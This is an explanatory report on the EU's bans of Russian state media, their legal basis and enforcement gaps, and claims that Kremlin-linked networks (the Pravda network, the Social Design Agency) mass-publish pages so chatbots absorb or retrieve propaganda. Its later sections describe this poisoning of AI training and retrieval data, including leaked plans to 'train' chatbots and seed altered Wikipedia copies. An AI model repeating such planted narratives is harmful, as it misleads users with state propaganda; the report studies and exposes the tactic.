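# European bans on Russian state media and the Kremlin's turn towards AI models

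## What has the EU banned, and what is being claimed about AI?

Since March 2022, the European Union has banned anyone from broadcasting, or helping to distribute, content from RT, Sputnik and a growing list of other Russian media outlets. Some journalists and researchers now claim that these outlets have begun publishing stories so that AI language models will absorb them and repeat them to readers the outlets can no longer reach directly.

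The claim comes in several versions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that researchers had caught chatbots citing Russian propaganda from an EU-sanctioned outlet. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a stronger version, "AI grooming", in which pro-Kremlin actors deliberately train language models to spread their narratives. The Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine, drawing on 73 internal documents that Bloomberg obtained, describes a project by the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under EU, US and British sanctions, to influence search results and language models. These versions need different evidence, because a chatbot may cite a Russian page without anyone in Moscow having planned it, and Moscow may have such a plan for reasons unrelated to the European bans.

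### RT and Sputnik

RT, formerly Russia Today, is a group of television channels and websites in several languages, and Sputnik is a news agency. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes both as state-owned. RT's French company, RT France, challenged the ban in the General Court of the European Union. According to the court's *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), a Moscow association called TV Novosti owned all of RT France, as well as the group's other channels, and the Russian state budget paid for almost all of TV Novosti. The state news agency RIA Novosti had set up the association in 2005.

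RT France told the judges that TV Novosti bought its output regardless of content. The group's global editor-in-chief had called RT an "information arm" for use against the Western world at crucial moments, such as a war.

### The ban of March 2022

The Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the ban on 1 March 2022, five days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. It took effect the next day. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022) added Article 2f to Regulation 833/2014, which has contained many of the EU's economic sanctions on Russia since 2014. Because it is a regulation, it binds people and companies in every member state without the need for a national law.

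Article 2f forbids "operators" from broadcasting any content by the outlets named in an annex, or from acting to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast. The ban includes distribution through cable, satellite, internet television, internet service providers, video-sharing platforms and applications, including pre-installed ones. A second paragraph suspends the outlets' broadcasting licences and distribution contracts. A separate article forbids anyone from knowingly and intentionally taking part in getting round the ban, for instance by standing in for a banned outlet.

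In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets "broadcast" as transmitting or distributing any type of content to an audience by any means, including short video extracts and single news items online. The Commission also treats the means of distribution named in the ban as examples. On its reading, the ban also binds search engines, social media, caching services and hosting companies, as well as an EU satellite firm that sells capacity to a company outside Europe for showing a banned channel there. Blocking a domain includes blocking its subdomains, and the ban also covers any new address that the outlet in substance runs. The guidance does not mention chatbots, and it is harder to determine whether a chatbot's answer counts as broadcasting.

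The article applies to distributors and imposes no duty on readers. The outlets and their staff may still conduct research and interviews in the Union. According to the Commission, journalists may also show extracts from a banned outlet to inform their audience about what it is putting out, as long as the extract is not a pretext for relaying the content.

For four years it was unclear how small an "operator" could be, since the regulation doesn't define the word. The Commission's guidance used to limit it to people engaged in commercial or professional activity. Then a case before a German court in Saarbrücken raised the question of whether three people suspected of posting RT Germany videos on a blog on four occasions in 2023 were operators. The blog was free to read and funded by donations, of which two of the three had received about €60,000 in sixteen months.

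In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) ruled that an operator is any person or company directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, paid or unpaid. The judges pointed out that the same regulation uses "economic operators" elsewhere to refer to businesses, and that exempting people who earn nothing would let them relay the banned channels freely. They also refused to exempt small or occasional postings, because people could then escape the ban by splitting the material into pieces. The Commission's narrower definition was guidance without legal force, and the Commission rewrote it two weeks after the judgment.

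### How the list grew

The annex began with six entries: RT's English, UK, German, French and Spanish services, and Sputnik. The Council has since added names in batches, usually as part of a larger "package" of sanctions. It had added eleven media organisations by June 2023, according to *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the EU* from the IIEA, a Dublin think tank. Five of the additions date from that month. Better Regulation's *Annex IV* (2023), a database copy of the amending text, lists them as RT Balkan, Oriental Review, Tsargrad, New Eastern Outlook and Katehon. Better Regulation's *Annex* (2024) lists four more from May 2024: Voice of Europe, RIA Novosti, Izvestija and Rossiiskaja Gazeta.

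The 16th package, in February 2025, banned eight more outlets. Babel's *Shadow fleet and propagandists* lists them as EADaily, Fondsk, Lenta, NewsFront, RuBaltic, SouthFront, the Strategic Culture Foundation and the military channel TV Zvezda. Meduza's *E.U. adopts 16th sanctions package against Russia, targeting gaming consoles, pro-state media* (2025) quotes the Council's stated reason, that the outlets had been "essential and instrumental" in supporting the war. The Council gave almost the same reason in 2022. By February 2025 the annex held roughly thirty entries, though the exact number depends on how one counts, since RT alone takes up several lines.

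Most of the first outlets the EU banned were RT's foreign-language services, which focused mainly on television. Later bans covered newspapers, a news agency and many websites that publish mainly text. This shift matters for the argument about AI because language models learn mostly from text.

In April 2026, with the 20th package, the Council tried something other than adding names. Banned outlets had been reappearing as mirror sites, which are copies of a blocked website under a new address, and a list of names is always late for those. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) therefore extends the ban to the online content of any "mirror entity" of a listed outlet. An entity counts as a mirror if it meets at least two of five criteria:

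- its content or feeds are substantially identical to the listed outlet's;
- it keeps the same branding, design or user interface;
- its ownership, control or management overlaps with the outlet's;
- the listed outlet's users are redirected or migrate to it;
- it runs on the same technical infrastructure, such as the code base, domains or applications.

A straightforward copy of RT's site under a new address passes this test easily. A site that republishes RT's articles under its own name, with its own design and on its own servers, meets only the first criterion, and a regulator would have to find a second. (The republishing itself may still break the original ban, as the Saarbrücken bloggers discovered.)

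Later packages in 2026 have focused on other things. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), from July, mentions eight individuals whom the EU accuses of spreading war propaganda, but no new outlets for the broadcasting list. In October foreign ministers approved sanctions on about 1,600 more people and organisations, more than half of them tied to ballistic missile production. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) calls this the 22nd package. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026) instead uses that number for measures on banks, energy, visas, sport and culture that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in late November.

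The bans are formally temporary. The first was to run until 31 July 2022, but the Council has kept extending it. According to Interfax (2026), the latest extension, in June 2026, runs to 31 July 2027.

### Banning the content and freezing the money

News reports often call an outlet "sanctioned" without saying whether they mean a distribution ban or an asset freeze. The distribution ban in Article 2f stops others from carrying the outlet's content but lets the outlet keep its bank account, offices and staff. Under a different law, Regulation 269/2014, an asset freeze covers everything a listed person or organisation owns in the EU and forbids anyone to make funds or "economic resources" available to them. Listed individuals also face a travel ban.

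In practice the two overlap. The Commission argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that content is an economic resource, since its owner can use it to sell advertising. It concludes that an asset freeze on an outlet also forbids broadcasting its content or supplying it with hosting, internet services or satellite capacity from which it could earn money. Courts need not share the Commission's interpretation, as the Saarbrücken case showed. A company in doubt about a Russian outlet therefore has to check more than one list.

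A third legal basis is the sanctions regime that the Council created in October 2024 for Russia's "hybrid" activities, meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as disinformation. The Council used it in April 2026 to freeze the assets of Euromore, a pro-Kremlin media platform, according to Agence Europe's *EU adopts sanctions against two entities responsible for Russia's hybrid activities* (2026). Since May 2025, the regime has also allowed the Council to suspend the broadcasting licences of Russian outlets involved in disinformation, according to *Russian hybrid threats*, a release from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

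The Council decides who is listed and the Commission explains the rules, but member states enforce both the distribution ban and the asset freezes. Media and telecoms regulators, along with the internet providers that have to block the sites, do much of the daily work on the distribution ban. Regulators in Lithuania, Austria and Estonia, for example, publish lists of domains, which the Commission calls indicative and incomplete. Asset freezes are applied first by the banks and companies that hold the money or supply the services, supervised by a national sanctions authority. Prosecutors handle violations. In Germany, relaying a banned channel carries three months to five years in prison, with a minimum of one year for a person who acts professionally.

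### RT France's challenge

RT France sued on 8 March 2022, a week after the ban. A Grand Chamber of fifteen judges at the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, decided the case in under five months.

RT France argued that a total ban on a news outlet is censorship, whatever the outlet's editorial line. It said it had never hidden its funding, and that nobody judges France 24's journalism by the fact that the French state pays for it. It also said that the French regulator had never sanctioned it and had renewed its agreement in 2020, and that guests on its programmes had called the invasion an act of aggression. It argued that still being free to do research and interviews was of little use, because its suppliers were leaving, its journalists could not get press cards and it was at risk of liquidation.

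The judges agreed that the ban interfered with freedom of expression. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such interference is lawful only if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the freedom intact, serves an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, and is proportionate. To be proportionate, it must be appropriate and necessary for that objective and no more onerous than the alternatives.

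The General Court of the European Union dealt with three of these fairly quickly. It found that the EU treaties gave the Council a legal basis for the ban, and that an outlet funded by the Russian state could have foreseen that large-scale support for a war might bring restrictions. The ban respected the essence of freedom of expression because it was temporary and reversible, and because RT France could still make programmes and sell them outside the Union. The judges added that the Council could keep the ban only while both Russia's aggression against Ukraine and its propaganda against the Union continued. They found that the ban served the general interest by protecting public order and security in the Union and by putting pressure on Moscow to stop the war.

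Most of the dispute was about proportionality. The court examined whether the Kremlin controlled RT France and found that the company could not point to any law or public document that guaranteed its independence from its Moscow owners. It also examined the channel's output. Before the invasion, RT France had published an article describing Donetsk and Luhansk as regions of Russia that Lenin had given to Ukraine. On the first day of the war, guest after guest presented the attack as defensive and blamed NATO or Kyiv. RT France offered other material in reply, but the judges found that it did not show balanced coverage overall. *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France's application* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022), the court's own summary, says that the limits on the channel's freedom were proportionate in this "extraordinary context". The urgency of the situation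 also excused the Council from hearing RT France before it imposed the ban.

The legal scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) wrote in *RT France v. Council*, within weeks of the ruling, that the court's reasoning raised serious questions and was arguably a deeply problematic use of European and international law. The judges relied partly on the ban being temporary, citing its original end date of 31 July 2022. That argument is certainly weaker now, because the ban will have lasted more than five years if it runs to its present end date. A court reviewing it again might want to explain more fully what counts as temporary.

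The judgment also rests on the facts that the Kremlin controlled one company and that the company had broadcast justifications for the war. Kremlin control is hard to prove for an anonymous website. The 2026 mirror rule partly avoids this problem, because shared ownership is only one of its five criteria and a regulator doesn't have to prove it.

### How a chatbot comes by a fact

A chatbot is a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers questions with an AI language model. It can get facts from its training data or from live search. Training data is the text from which the model learns before its release. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting text, rather than storing the pages themselves. What the model learns this way stops at a certain date, and usually can't be reliably traced to a source. In live search, also called retrieval, the chatbot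 looks up web pages as it answers and bases its reply on what it reads, often with links. Reporters Without Borders saw live search at work in June and August 2026. The Insider reported that when its testers asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets, several returned headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts. The difference matters for keeping propaganda out, because live search soon stops finding a page that has been taken down, while a model that has already learned from the page keeps what it learned until its developer retrains or replaces it.

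## Did the bans keep Russian state media from European readers?

One assumption in the argument about AI is that the banned outlets lost their readers in Europe. Early traffic figures mostly support this. Balint, Wildon and colleagues (2022) at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, looked at 69 news sites in *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*. The sites belonged to RT and to Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that runs Sputnik. Visits from EU countries fell 74%, from an average of 54 million a month in summer 2021 to 14 million in June 2022. Worldwide visits fell by only 18%, so a general loss of interest can't explain most of the European decline.

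The figures are estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb, and the breakdown by country covers only each site's five largest national audiences. People who used a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, could also be missing from the European count. The true fall may therefore have been smaller. The change also varied by country, with visits from Austria falling by 3% and those from Estonia and the Netherlands rising several-fold.

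RT and Sputnik lost more of the people who came across them by chance than of those who already knew where to look. Worldwide, visits through search engines fell by almost 100% and visits through social media by 70%, while visits by people who went directly to the sites fell by 40%.

RT and Sputnik had small online audiences in some European countries even before the bans. According to bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, the websites and apps of RT and Sputnik each reached less than 1% of people a month in Ireland, Finland and Italy before the invasion. They reached a larger share in Spain, Germany and France.

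### Offices, licences and accounts

The ban took away RT's European broadcasting licences but did not close its offices. *How RT France content remains in the EU information space despite sanctions* (2025), by the Ukrainian civil society organisation CEDEM, traces what happened to the French channel, which started in 2017 with 150 staff and a €20 million budget. After March 2022 its staff near Paris kept making programmes for places where the channel was still legal, including French-speaking Africa. In January 2023 France froze the company's assets, the office stopped work, and that April a commercial court declared the company bankrupt. RT now produces the channel from Moscow. Sputnik's French service ended much sooner, and its website published nothing after 4 March 2022, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that tracks foreign interference.

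The outlets also lost most of their official presence on large platforms. Google removed RT and Sputnik from its European search results, and visits to their sites from Facebook fell to almost nothing. By May 2025 X was withholding most of the banned outlets' official accounts from users in the EU, although ISD's *Holding the line* (2025) found that Europeans could still view accounts linked to 11 outlets.

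None of these studies measured how much advertising revenue the outlets lost. That loss probably mattered less than the lost audience, at least to state-funded RT.

### What happened on Twitter and Facebook

Traffic figures can't separate the ban's effects from those of other events in March 2022. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, tried to isolate its effect on what people posted on Twitter, now X. They collected 677,780 tweets about the war, posted by 146,633 users between 22 February and 15 March 2022. The users lived in five EU countries (Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy) and in Britain and Switzerland, where people could still see RT and Sputnik on Twitter. GPT-4o-mini, an AI language model, labelled each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian.

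The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in pro-Russian posting among EU users after the ban with the change among British and Swiss users over the same days. This removes the influence of events that affected both groups equally, such as news from the front. By this measure, the ban reduced EU users' pro-Russian tweets by 13.6%.

A stricter version also compares users "connected" to RT or Sputnik with everyone else. Connected users had interacted with the outlets before the ban, or with somebody who had. If the ban caused the decline, it should be larger among these users, and it was. Their pro-Russian output fell by 21.7%, or about one tweet every nine days per person.

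Nearly all of the overall decline came from tweets that never mentioned the banned outlets. Only 356 users in the sample had cited them in pro-Russian tweets. Caesmann and colleagues suggest that RT and Sputnik had been supplying other users with daily topics and arguments to repeat. In support of this, the share of EU users' tweets that covered the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17%.

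Other propaganda accounts did not make up for the loss of the banned outlets. Among users who had posted pro-Russian tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban, output fell by 14.5%, and their tweets did not attract noticeably more likes, replies or retweets. The Russian state news agency TASS, which the EU had not banned, showed no detectable increase either.

The decline continued through the two weeks that the researchers could observe before Britain introduced its own ban on 18 March. An earlier version of the paper, *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect faded within two weeks and that the most active pro-Russian accounts may even have posted more. That version used only English-language tweets and scored them by how closely they resembled the messages of Russian or Ukrainian officials.

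The 2026 version is more convincing because it includes other languages and gets similar results from two ways of classifying tweets. Its exact percentages are still uncertain. Without the French users, the estimate for connected users falls by about half and is no longer statistically significant. RT and Sputnik may also have focused more on countries where they were still available, which would have increased pro-Russian posting in the comparison group and made the ban look more effective than it was.

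*Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) covers a longer period, tracking 492 public Facebook groups in nine western European countries for three months before and after the ban. The groups regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy media, so their members were a likely audience for Russian propaganda. Links to RT and Sputnik collapsed, and other pro-Russian sites did not take their place. But among the 50 Telegram channels that the groups shared most, the number spreading pro-Russian claims about Ukraine rose from 7 to 14. The study has no comparison group outside the EU, and the war itself could have made such channels more popular.

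### Why website blocks often fail

For *Holding the line*, ISD tested whether internet providers block the banned websites, using 58 web addresses belonging to 26 outlets. Analysts tried each address through the three largest providers in each of six EU countries, for a total of 1,044 attempts. The providers blocked 247 of those attempts, or just under 24%.

| Country | Addresses blocked by its three largest providers, out of 58 |
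|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 each |
| France | 14 to 28 each |
| Italy | more than two-thirds by one provider, none by the other two |
| Czech Republic | 17 at most |
| Poland | fewer than 10 each |
| Slovakia | none |

The overall rate somewhat understates how widely the best-known site, rt.com, was blocked, because it gives obscure addresses the same weight. Nine of the 18 providers blocked RT's main website, which still left it open at half of the largest providers more than three years after the ban.

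One reason is that the EU's lists name organisations and leave others to work out which web addresses belong to them. Sputnik benefited from this, intentionally or not, when it moved from sputniknews.com to sputnikglobe.com in April 2023. OONI's *Internet sanctions on Russian media* found that hardly any providers were blocking the new address five months later. (OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, measures internet censorship.) In ISD's test, two years after the move, only one of the 18 providers blocked it.

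The usual blocking method is also weak. To open a website, a device first looks up the site's numerical address through a directory service called a DNS resolver. An internet provider blocks a site by stopping its own resolver from returning that address. But many phones, browsers and routers use a resolver from another company, such as Google or Cloudflare, sometimes without the owner knowing. ISD sent five requests for the banned site Lenta through a German provider that blocked it. The three that went to the provider's resolver failed, and the two that went to a Russian company's resolver succeeded.

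National law also complicates enforcement. Slovakia's security authority had temporary powers to block pro-Russian websites, but the powers expired in September 2022 and parliament did not renew them. The EU regulation still applies in Slovakia, yet the three providers there blocked none of the sites.

### Mirror sites

RT created its own way around the blocks. On 6 March 2022, four days after the ban took effect, it registered swentr.site ("rtnews" backwards), which leads to a mirror of its main site. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*, from April 2026, reported that the address still opened throughout the EU. The Council adopted its rule on mirror sites that same month, so this finding can't show whether the rule works.

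Balint and colleagues had found 19 such copies in 2022, at least 12 of them created after the ban. That June, the copies drew 3.3 million visits from the EU, nearly a quarter of the remaining European traffic. RT's Spanish-language Twitter account promoted one new address in April, gradually replaced it with another from mid-May, and began adding a third at the end of June.

A new web address costs little and takes minutes to set up, while a regulator has to find it, link it to a banned outlet and notify internet providers. In 2023, OONI researchers found that German and Austrian providers had blocked at least some copies of RT's German site, but Spanish providers had blocked neither of the two Spanish copies tested.

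Ownership can also be hard to prove. Several copies of RT's French site used a Russian registrar and servers that suggested a connection with RT, but CEDEM also found a copy, registered in October 2024, that had no technical link to RT and appeared to have been made by outsiders. Regulators no longer have to prove ownership under the 2026 rule, but they still have to find the sites.

### European sites that reprint RT and Sputnik

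Other websites copy RT's articles and publish them under their own names. Balint and colleagues searched Google for the headlines of 66 RT articles that portrayed Ukrainian refugees negatively and found 112 sites that had reprinted RT articles in full, many with no visible connection to RT.

In more recent monitoring, Insight News Media counted over 500 reprints of Russian state media in ten European countries over twelve months, according to the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24. Two of the ten, Norway and Switzerland, are outside the EU. The Czech-language site CZ24.news accounted for 38 of the reprints. All nine Russian-sourced articles that the monitors recorded on the Dutch site Frontnieuws came from RT. The Slovak site Infovojna moved from a .sk address to .bz and then to .com after repeated blocks.

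The monitors chose sites that they already considered aligned with the Kremlin, so the total is weak evidence about European media in general. But it shows that people can read RT's articles in Czech or Dutch without visiting RT, and possibly without knowing the source.

Reprint sites are hard to deal with because many of them are local publications with their own staff and some original articles. The Court of Justice's ruling on the Saarbrücken bloggers means that even an unpaid editor can break the ban by reposting banned material. But prosecutors have to show that particular articles came from a banned outlet, which is laborious if the site has translated them and removed the credit. They also have to distinguish relaying banned material from reporting on it. The Swiss weekly *Weltwoche* took a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence service from RT and repeated it, telling readers that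 RT was close to the Kremlin. An EU newspaper that did the same might reasonably argue that it was informing its readers about Russian propaganda.

Some of the republishers are beyond the reach of EU prosecutors. CEDEM found sites registered in Benin and Mali that regularly reposted articles from RT's French service. SimilarWeb's figures suggest that the Malian site, Echosmedias, has its main audience in France.

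### The Pravda network

The Pravda network does this automatically and on a much larger scale. It is a group of websites that translate and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts in dozens of languages. DFRLab found that the network's five largest sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The EU has banned RIA Novosti, Lenta and RT, but not TASS. For Komsomolskaya Pravda, DFRLab mentions sanctions only on one correspondent.

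This mixture makes the network awkward to sanction. An article on a Pravda site may come from a banned outlet, a legal one or an anonymous Telegram channel. Because the sites combine many sources, they probably don't count as mirrors of any single outlet. The EU sanctioned the company behind the network in 2025, but the sites have kept publishing. CEDEM found that a Russian registrar's privacy service hides the owners' names and that Cloudflare's services mask the servers' location.

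The network may still be easier to block than its many addresses suggest. Four of the five French-language addresses that CEDEM examined were subdomains of news-pravda.com, so a provider could block all four by blocking that domain.

DFRLab's main example is less clearly about banned media, because the claim did not start with a sanctioned outlet. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels reported that President Zelenskyy had described the situation at the front as "catastrophic" in a call with the Belgian prime minister. No government had mentioned such a call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place. The story came from the website of Radio Prima, a small Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. The case shows how quickly the network can spread a claim across languages.

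Few people seem to read these sites directly. The two busiest French-language Pravda addresses had about 137,000 and 194,000 visits in December 2024.

### How many readers are left

ISD also estimated how many people in its six countries were still visiting the banned outlets in 2025. Most of the 58 addresses had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month from any one country. The main exception was Germany, which had the most consistent blocking. Five sites had more than 50,000 visitors each there, and three of those had hundreds of thousands. In Italy, where two of the three providers blocked nothing, no site had more than 30,000. Demand therefore seems to matter at least as much as blocking, since people who want to read RT can usually find a way and unblocked sites attract little traffic where few people are interested.

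These figures count individual visitors, while those from 2022 count visits, so they can't show whether the outlets have won back any of the audience they lost. They do show that Russian state media can still reach Europeans. The bans removed RT and Sputnik from television and largely from search results and social media feeds, where people come across news without looking for it. The remaining audience is smaller and mostly seeks the outlets out, though an unknown number of people also read their articles on other sites.

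## What is the evidence that Russian outlets now write for AI models?

The Pravda network publishes far more than its few visitors could read. To some researchers, this suggests that the material is also meant for the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. They use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that these models will learn it or find it, and then repeat it.

### Where the argument comes from

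The term goes back to *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, which the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, published on 26 February 2025. Its researchers had spent several months examining 108 new domains and subdomains of the Pravda network. They concluded that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content.

Eight days later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, stated the same claim as fact. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote that the network was trying to change chatbots' answers by getting its content into the data they retrieve. They also tested ten chatbots, which repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

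News outlets then widened the claim. Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, from 7 March 2025, reported NewsGuard's audit and said that "Russian propaganda mills have pivoted to manipulating AI models". This described a change of direction by a whole country, although NewsGuard had described one network. Gizmodo did not mention the EU's bans. Its article can't be coverage of the report attributed to Pavel Gurov, which dates from November 2026, twenty months later. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data, whereas NewsGuard had written about data that chatbots retrieve.

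The argument has since spread widely. EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project for tracking Russian disinformation, cites a think-tank report by Halyna Padalko that describes Russia as moving beyond traditional propaganda towards exploiting language models. In Australia, according to UTS, the broadcaster ABC claimed in May 2025 that a site called Pravda Australia was trying to "poison" chatbots before the federal election. That November, another broadcaster, SBS, ran a feature quoting the head of Australia's security service. But the remarks UTS quotes from him are a general warning about AI, radicalisation and disinformation, and don't mention chatbots learning from Russian websites.

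Some recent versions of the argument contain old figures. *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026), a translated article that two Czech bloggers published on 20 November 2026, repeats NewsGuard's results from March 2025 without dating the tests. Ten days later, Boliński (2026) told Polish readers in *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty* that Russian and Israeli propaganda factories produce thousands of articles a day and that chatbots draw their answers from them. A reader who finds the argument in five places may therefore be reading the same two reports from early 2025 each time.

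### What the Pravda network looks like

In its audit, NewsGuard describes the network as based in Moscow. Gizmodo, summarising the audit, links the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Published starting dates for the network include 2014, 2022 and 2023, and probably differ because some researchers count older Russian-language sites and others start with the foreign-language ones.

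The network has about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in many languages, according to the article that the Czech bloggers translated. It is usually said to have published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which is nearly 10,000 a day, or about 2,000 a month for each site. This figure is best treated as a rough estimate, because Gizmodo credits it to NewsGuard's research while the Czech post credits it to Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation.

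The average site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to SimilarWeb figures in the Czech post, so if both numbers are roughly right, a typical Pravda site published more articles than it had visitors.

That average may be too low. It implies fewer than 150,000 monthly visitors for the whole network, but the two busiest French-language addresses alone had more than twice that many visits in a month, according to CEDEM. Both figures could be right, since one person can make many visits, but some of the sites clearly had readers.

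### Does a lack of readers prove that machines are the audience?

The case that the network writes for machines rests on its volume, automation and low traffic. The American Sunlight Project describes its pages as largely identical and automated. A publisher who wanted human readers would presumably put some of that effort into making the sites more worth reading. AI developers' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, can collect pages whether or not people would want to read them.

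But there are other reasons to build such a network. One is to reach people through search engines. Lawfare describes the network as trying to dominate search engines as well as infect AI models, and publishing many pages could serve both purposes. Another is to make a claim look widely reported. People may find a claim more believable if they see it on several apparently separate sites, and social media accounts can link to any of them as a source. The operator might also publish so many articles because a client pays by the article or likes large numbers in a report.

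The low traffic might also simply be a failure. Plenty of websites have few readers without having been designed for machines.

Later researchers have been more confident about the motive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. The researchers found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that AI developers use as training data. This is important evidence of where the pages end up, but it adds little evidence of intent, because crawlers collect pages regardless of why someone published them.

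The best reason to suspect that the network is aimed at machines may be that it was still publishing in 2026, years after it should have been obvious that few people were visiting. An operator who cared mainly about visitors would probably have changed the sites or closed most of them by then. But someone may also have kept paying for a project that didn't work, since this is not rare in government contracting.

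### What Dougan and Russian officials have said

Many people who make this argument quote John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine who fled to Russia and has run fake news websites from there. In a speech to a Russian audience, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Gizmodo dates the speech to 2024. The Czech post, following its source, places it at a Moscow conference "at the beginning of the year", apparently 2025.

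Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating among people who make pro-Kremlin propaganda. It is weak evidence about the Pravda network, since neither Gizmodo nor the Czech post describes him as running it. He also had an interest in making the idea sound promising, because he was telling potential supporters what "we" could do.

His best-known success involved people rather than AI models. In late 2023 his site DC Weekly carried an English version of a false story about a yacht belonging to President Zelenskyy, which had also run in the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. Lyndell (2026) describes in *Putin's “Doppelgängers”*, an investigation for The Insider, how the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted it. JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelenskyy's ministers could buy a bigger yacht.

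Senior Russian officials have also complained about the output of AI models, but they have mostly called for Russian control over AI systems. At an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, Vladimir Putin called Western search engines and generative models selective and biased, and said Russia must train models from a Russian perspective. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Official Says Russian AI Must Carry State Ideology* reports a similar argument from a Kremlin official who wants Russia to shape the ideology of AI systems instead of letting foreign systems influence the public. Neither official described a plan to fill foreign chatbots with propaganda, although a government that wants control over AI systems might well approve of one.

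### The Social Design Agency files

In 2026, leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA) provided much more direct evidence of intent. The SDA is a sanctioned Moscow company that was also behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that copies the look of Western news outlets to spread false stories. Several newsrooms have worked on the leak. For Bloomberg, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. The material dates from May 2023 to April 2026 and includes project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

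Most of the documents carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine, partly because some resemble SDA documents that the US Justice Department and European media published in 2024. Baker and Bengani also checked 42 websites that appear in screenshots of the operation's publishing system. They used historical internet records to confirm that all 42 had existed. Almost all had shared one Russian internet address that also appears in the files, and this match would be difficult to fake.

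A plan called "Project 2026" covers work in several countries. A document on the German project, dated 15 January 2026, lists 200,000 web pages as already created. The project's monthly targets were to edit 100 articles for search engines and use them to "train" six AI platforms. For Armenia, the agency proposed copying Wikipedia and having editors insert Russia-friendly material into the copy. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia* describes one goal as making ChatGPT and similar systems give Kremlin-friendly answers about politicians.

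The files are far better evidence than an inference from web traffic, because the people doing the work wrote that AI models were a target. They also connect the work to the Russian state. In the chats, the Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova discussed funding and approvals. In July 2024 she told colleagues they were waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff.

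It is less clear what the agency meant by "train". Only ChatGPT's developer can train it in the usual sense. The agency may have meant getting its pages into the search results that chatbots read, or pasting articles into conversations and hoping the developer would later use them for training. Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg she expected the agency to flood search engines with pages that refer to one another, as an "indirect way" into chatbots.

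### How much of the plan exists

The German document does not name the websites that hold the 200,000 pages, and Bloomberg did not report finding them, so the pages are only the agency's claim. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, summarising the German news site T-Online, reports that Germany's domestic intelligence service knew of the leak and was still assessing it.

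There is more public evidence of the Armenian project. Baker and Bengani found three sites, registered in January 2026, with Armenia-related pages copied from Wikipedia. Somebody had removed references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union from one page about the Armenian diaspora. The files proposed hosting the project in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the host of one site had an office there. The hosting company suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election, which Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won decisively despite the campaign against him.

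The pages Bloomberg describes were in Russian, which makes them an odd way to influence a chatbot's answers to questions in Armenian, though many Armenians read Russian and language models can carry information from one language to another.

Reports also differ on the project's size. The Khodorkovsky Blog's *Projects 2026*, an English translation of the planning file, says that the servers are running and a database "already holds over 50,000" items. Media.am, an Armenian site, describes these as edited pages. JAMnews instead reports a goal of creating more than 50,000 Wikipedia-style websites. That would be a much larger project, and its report looks like a misreading.

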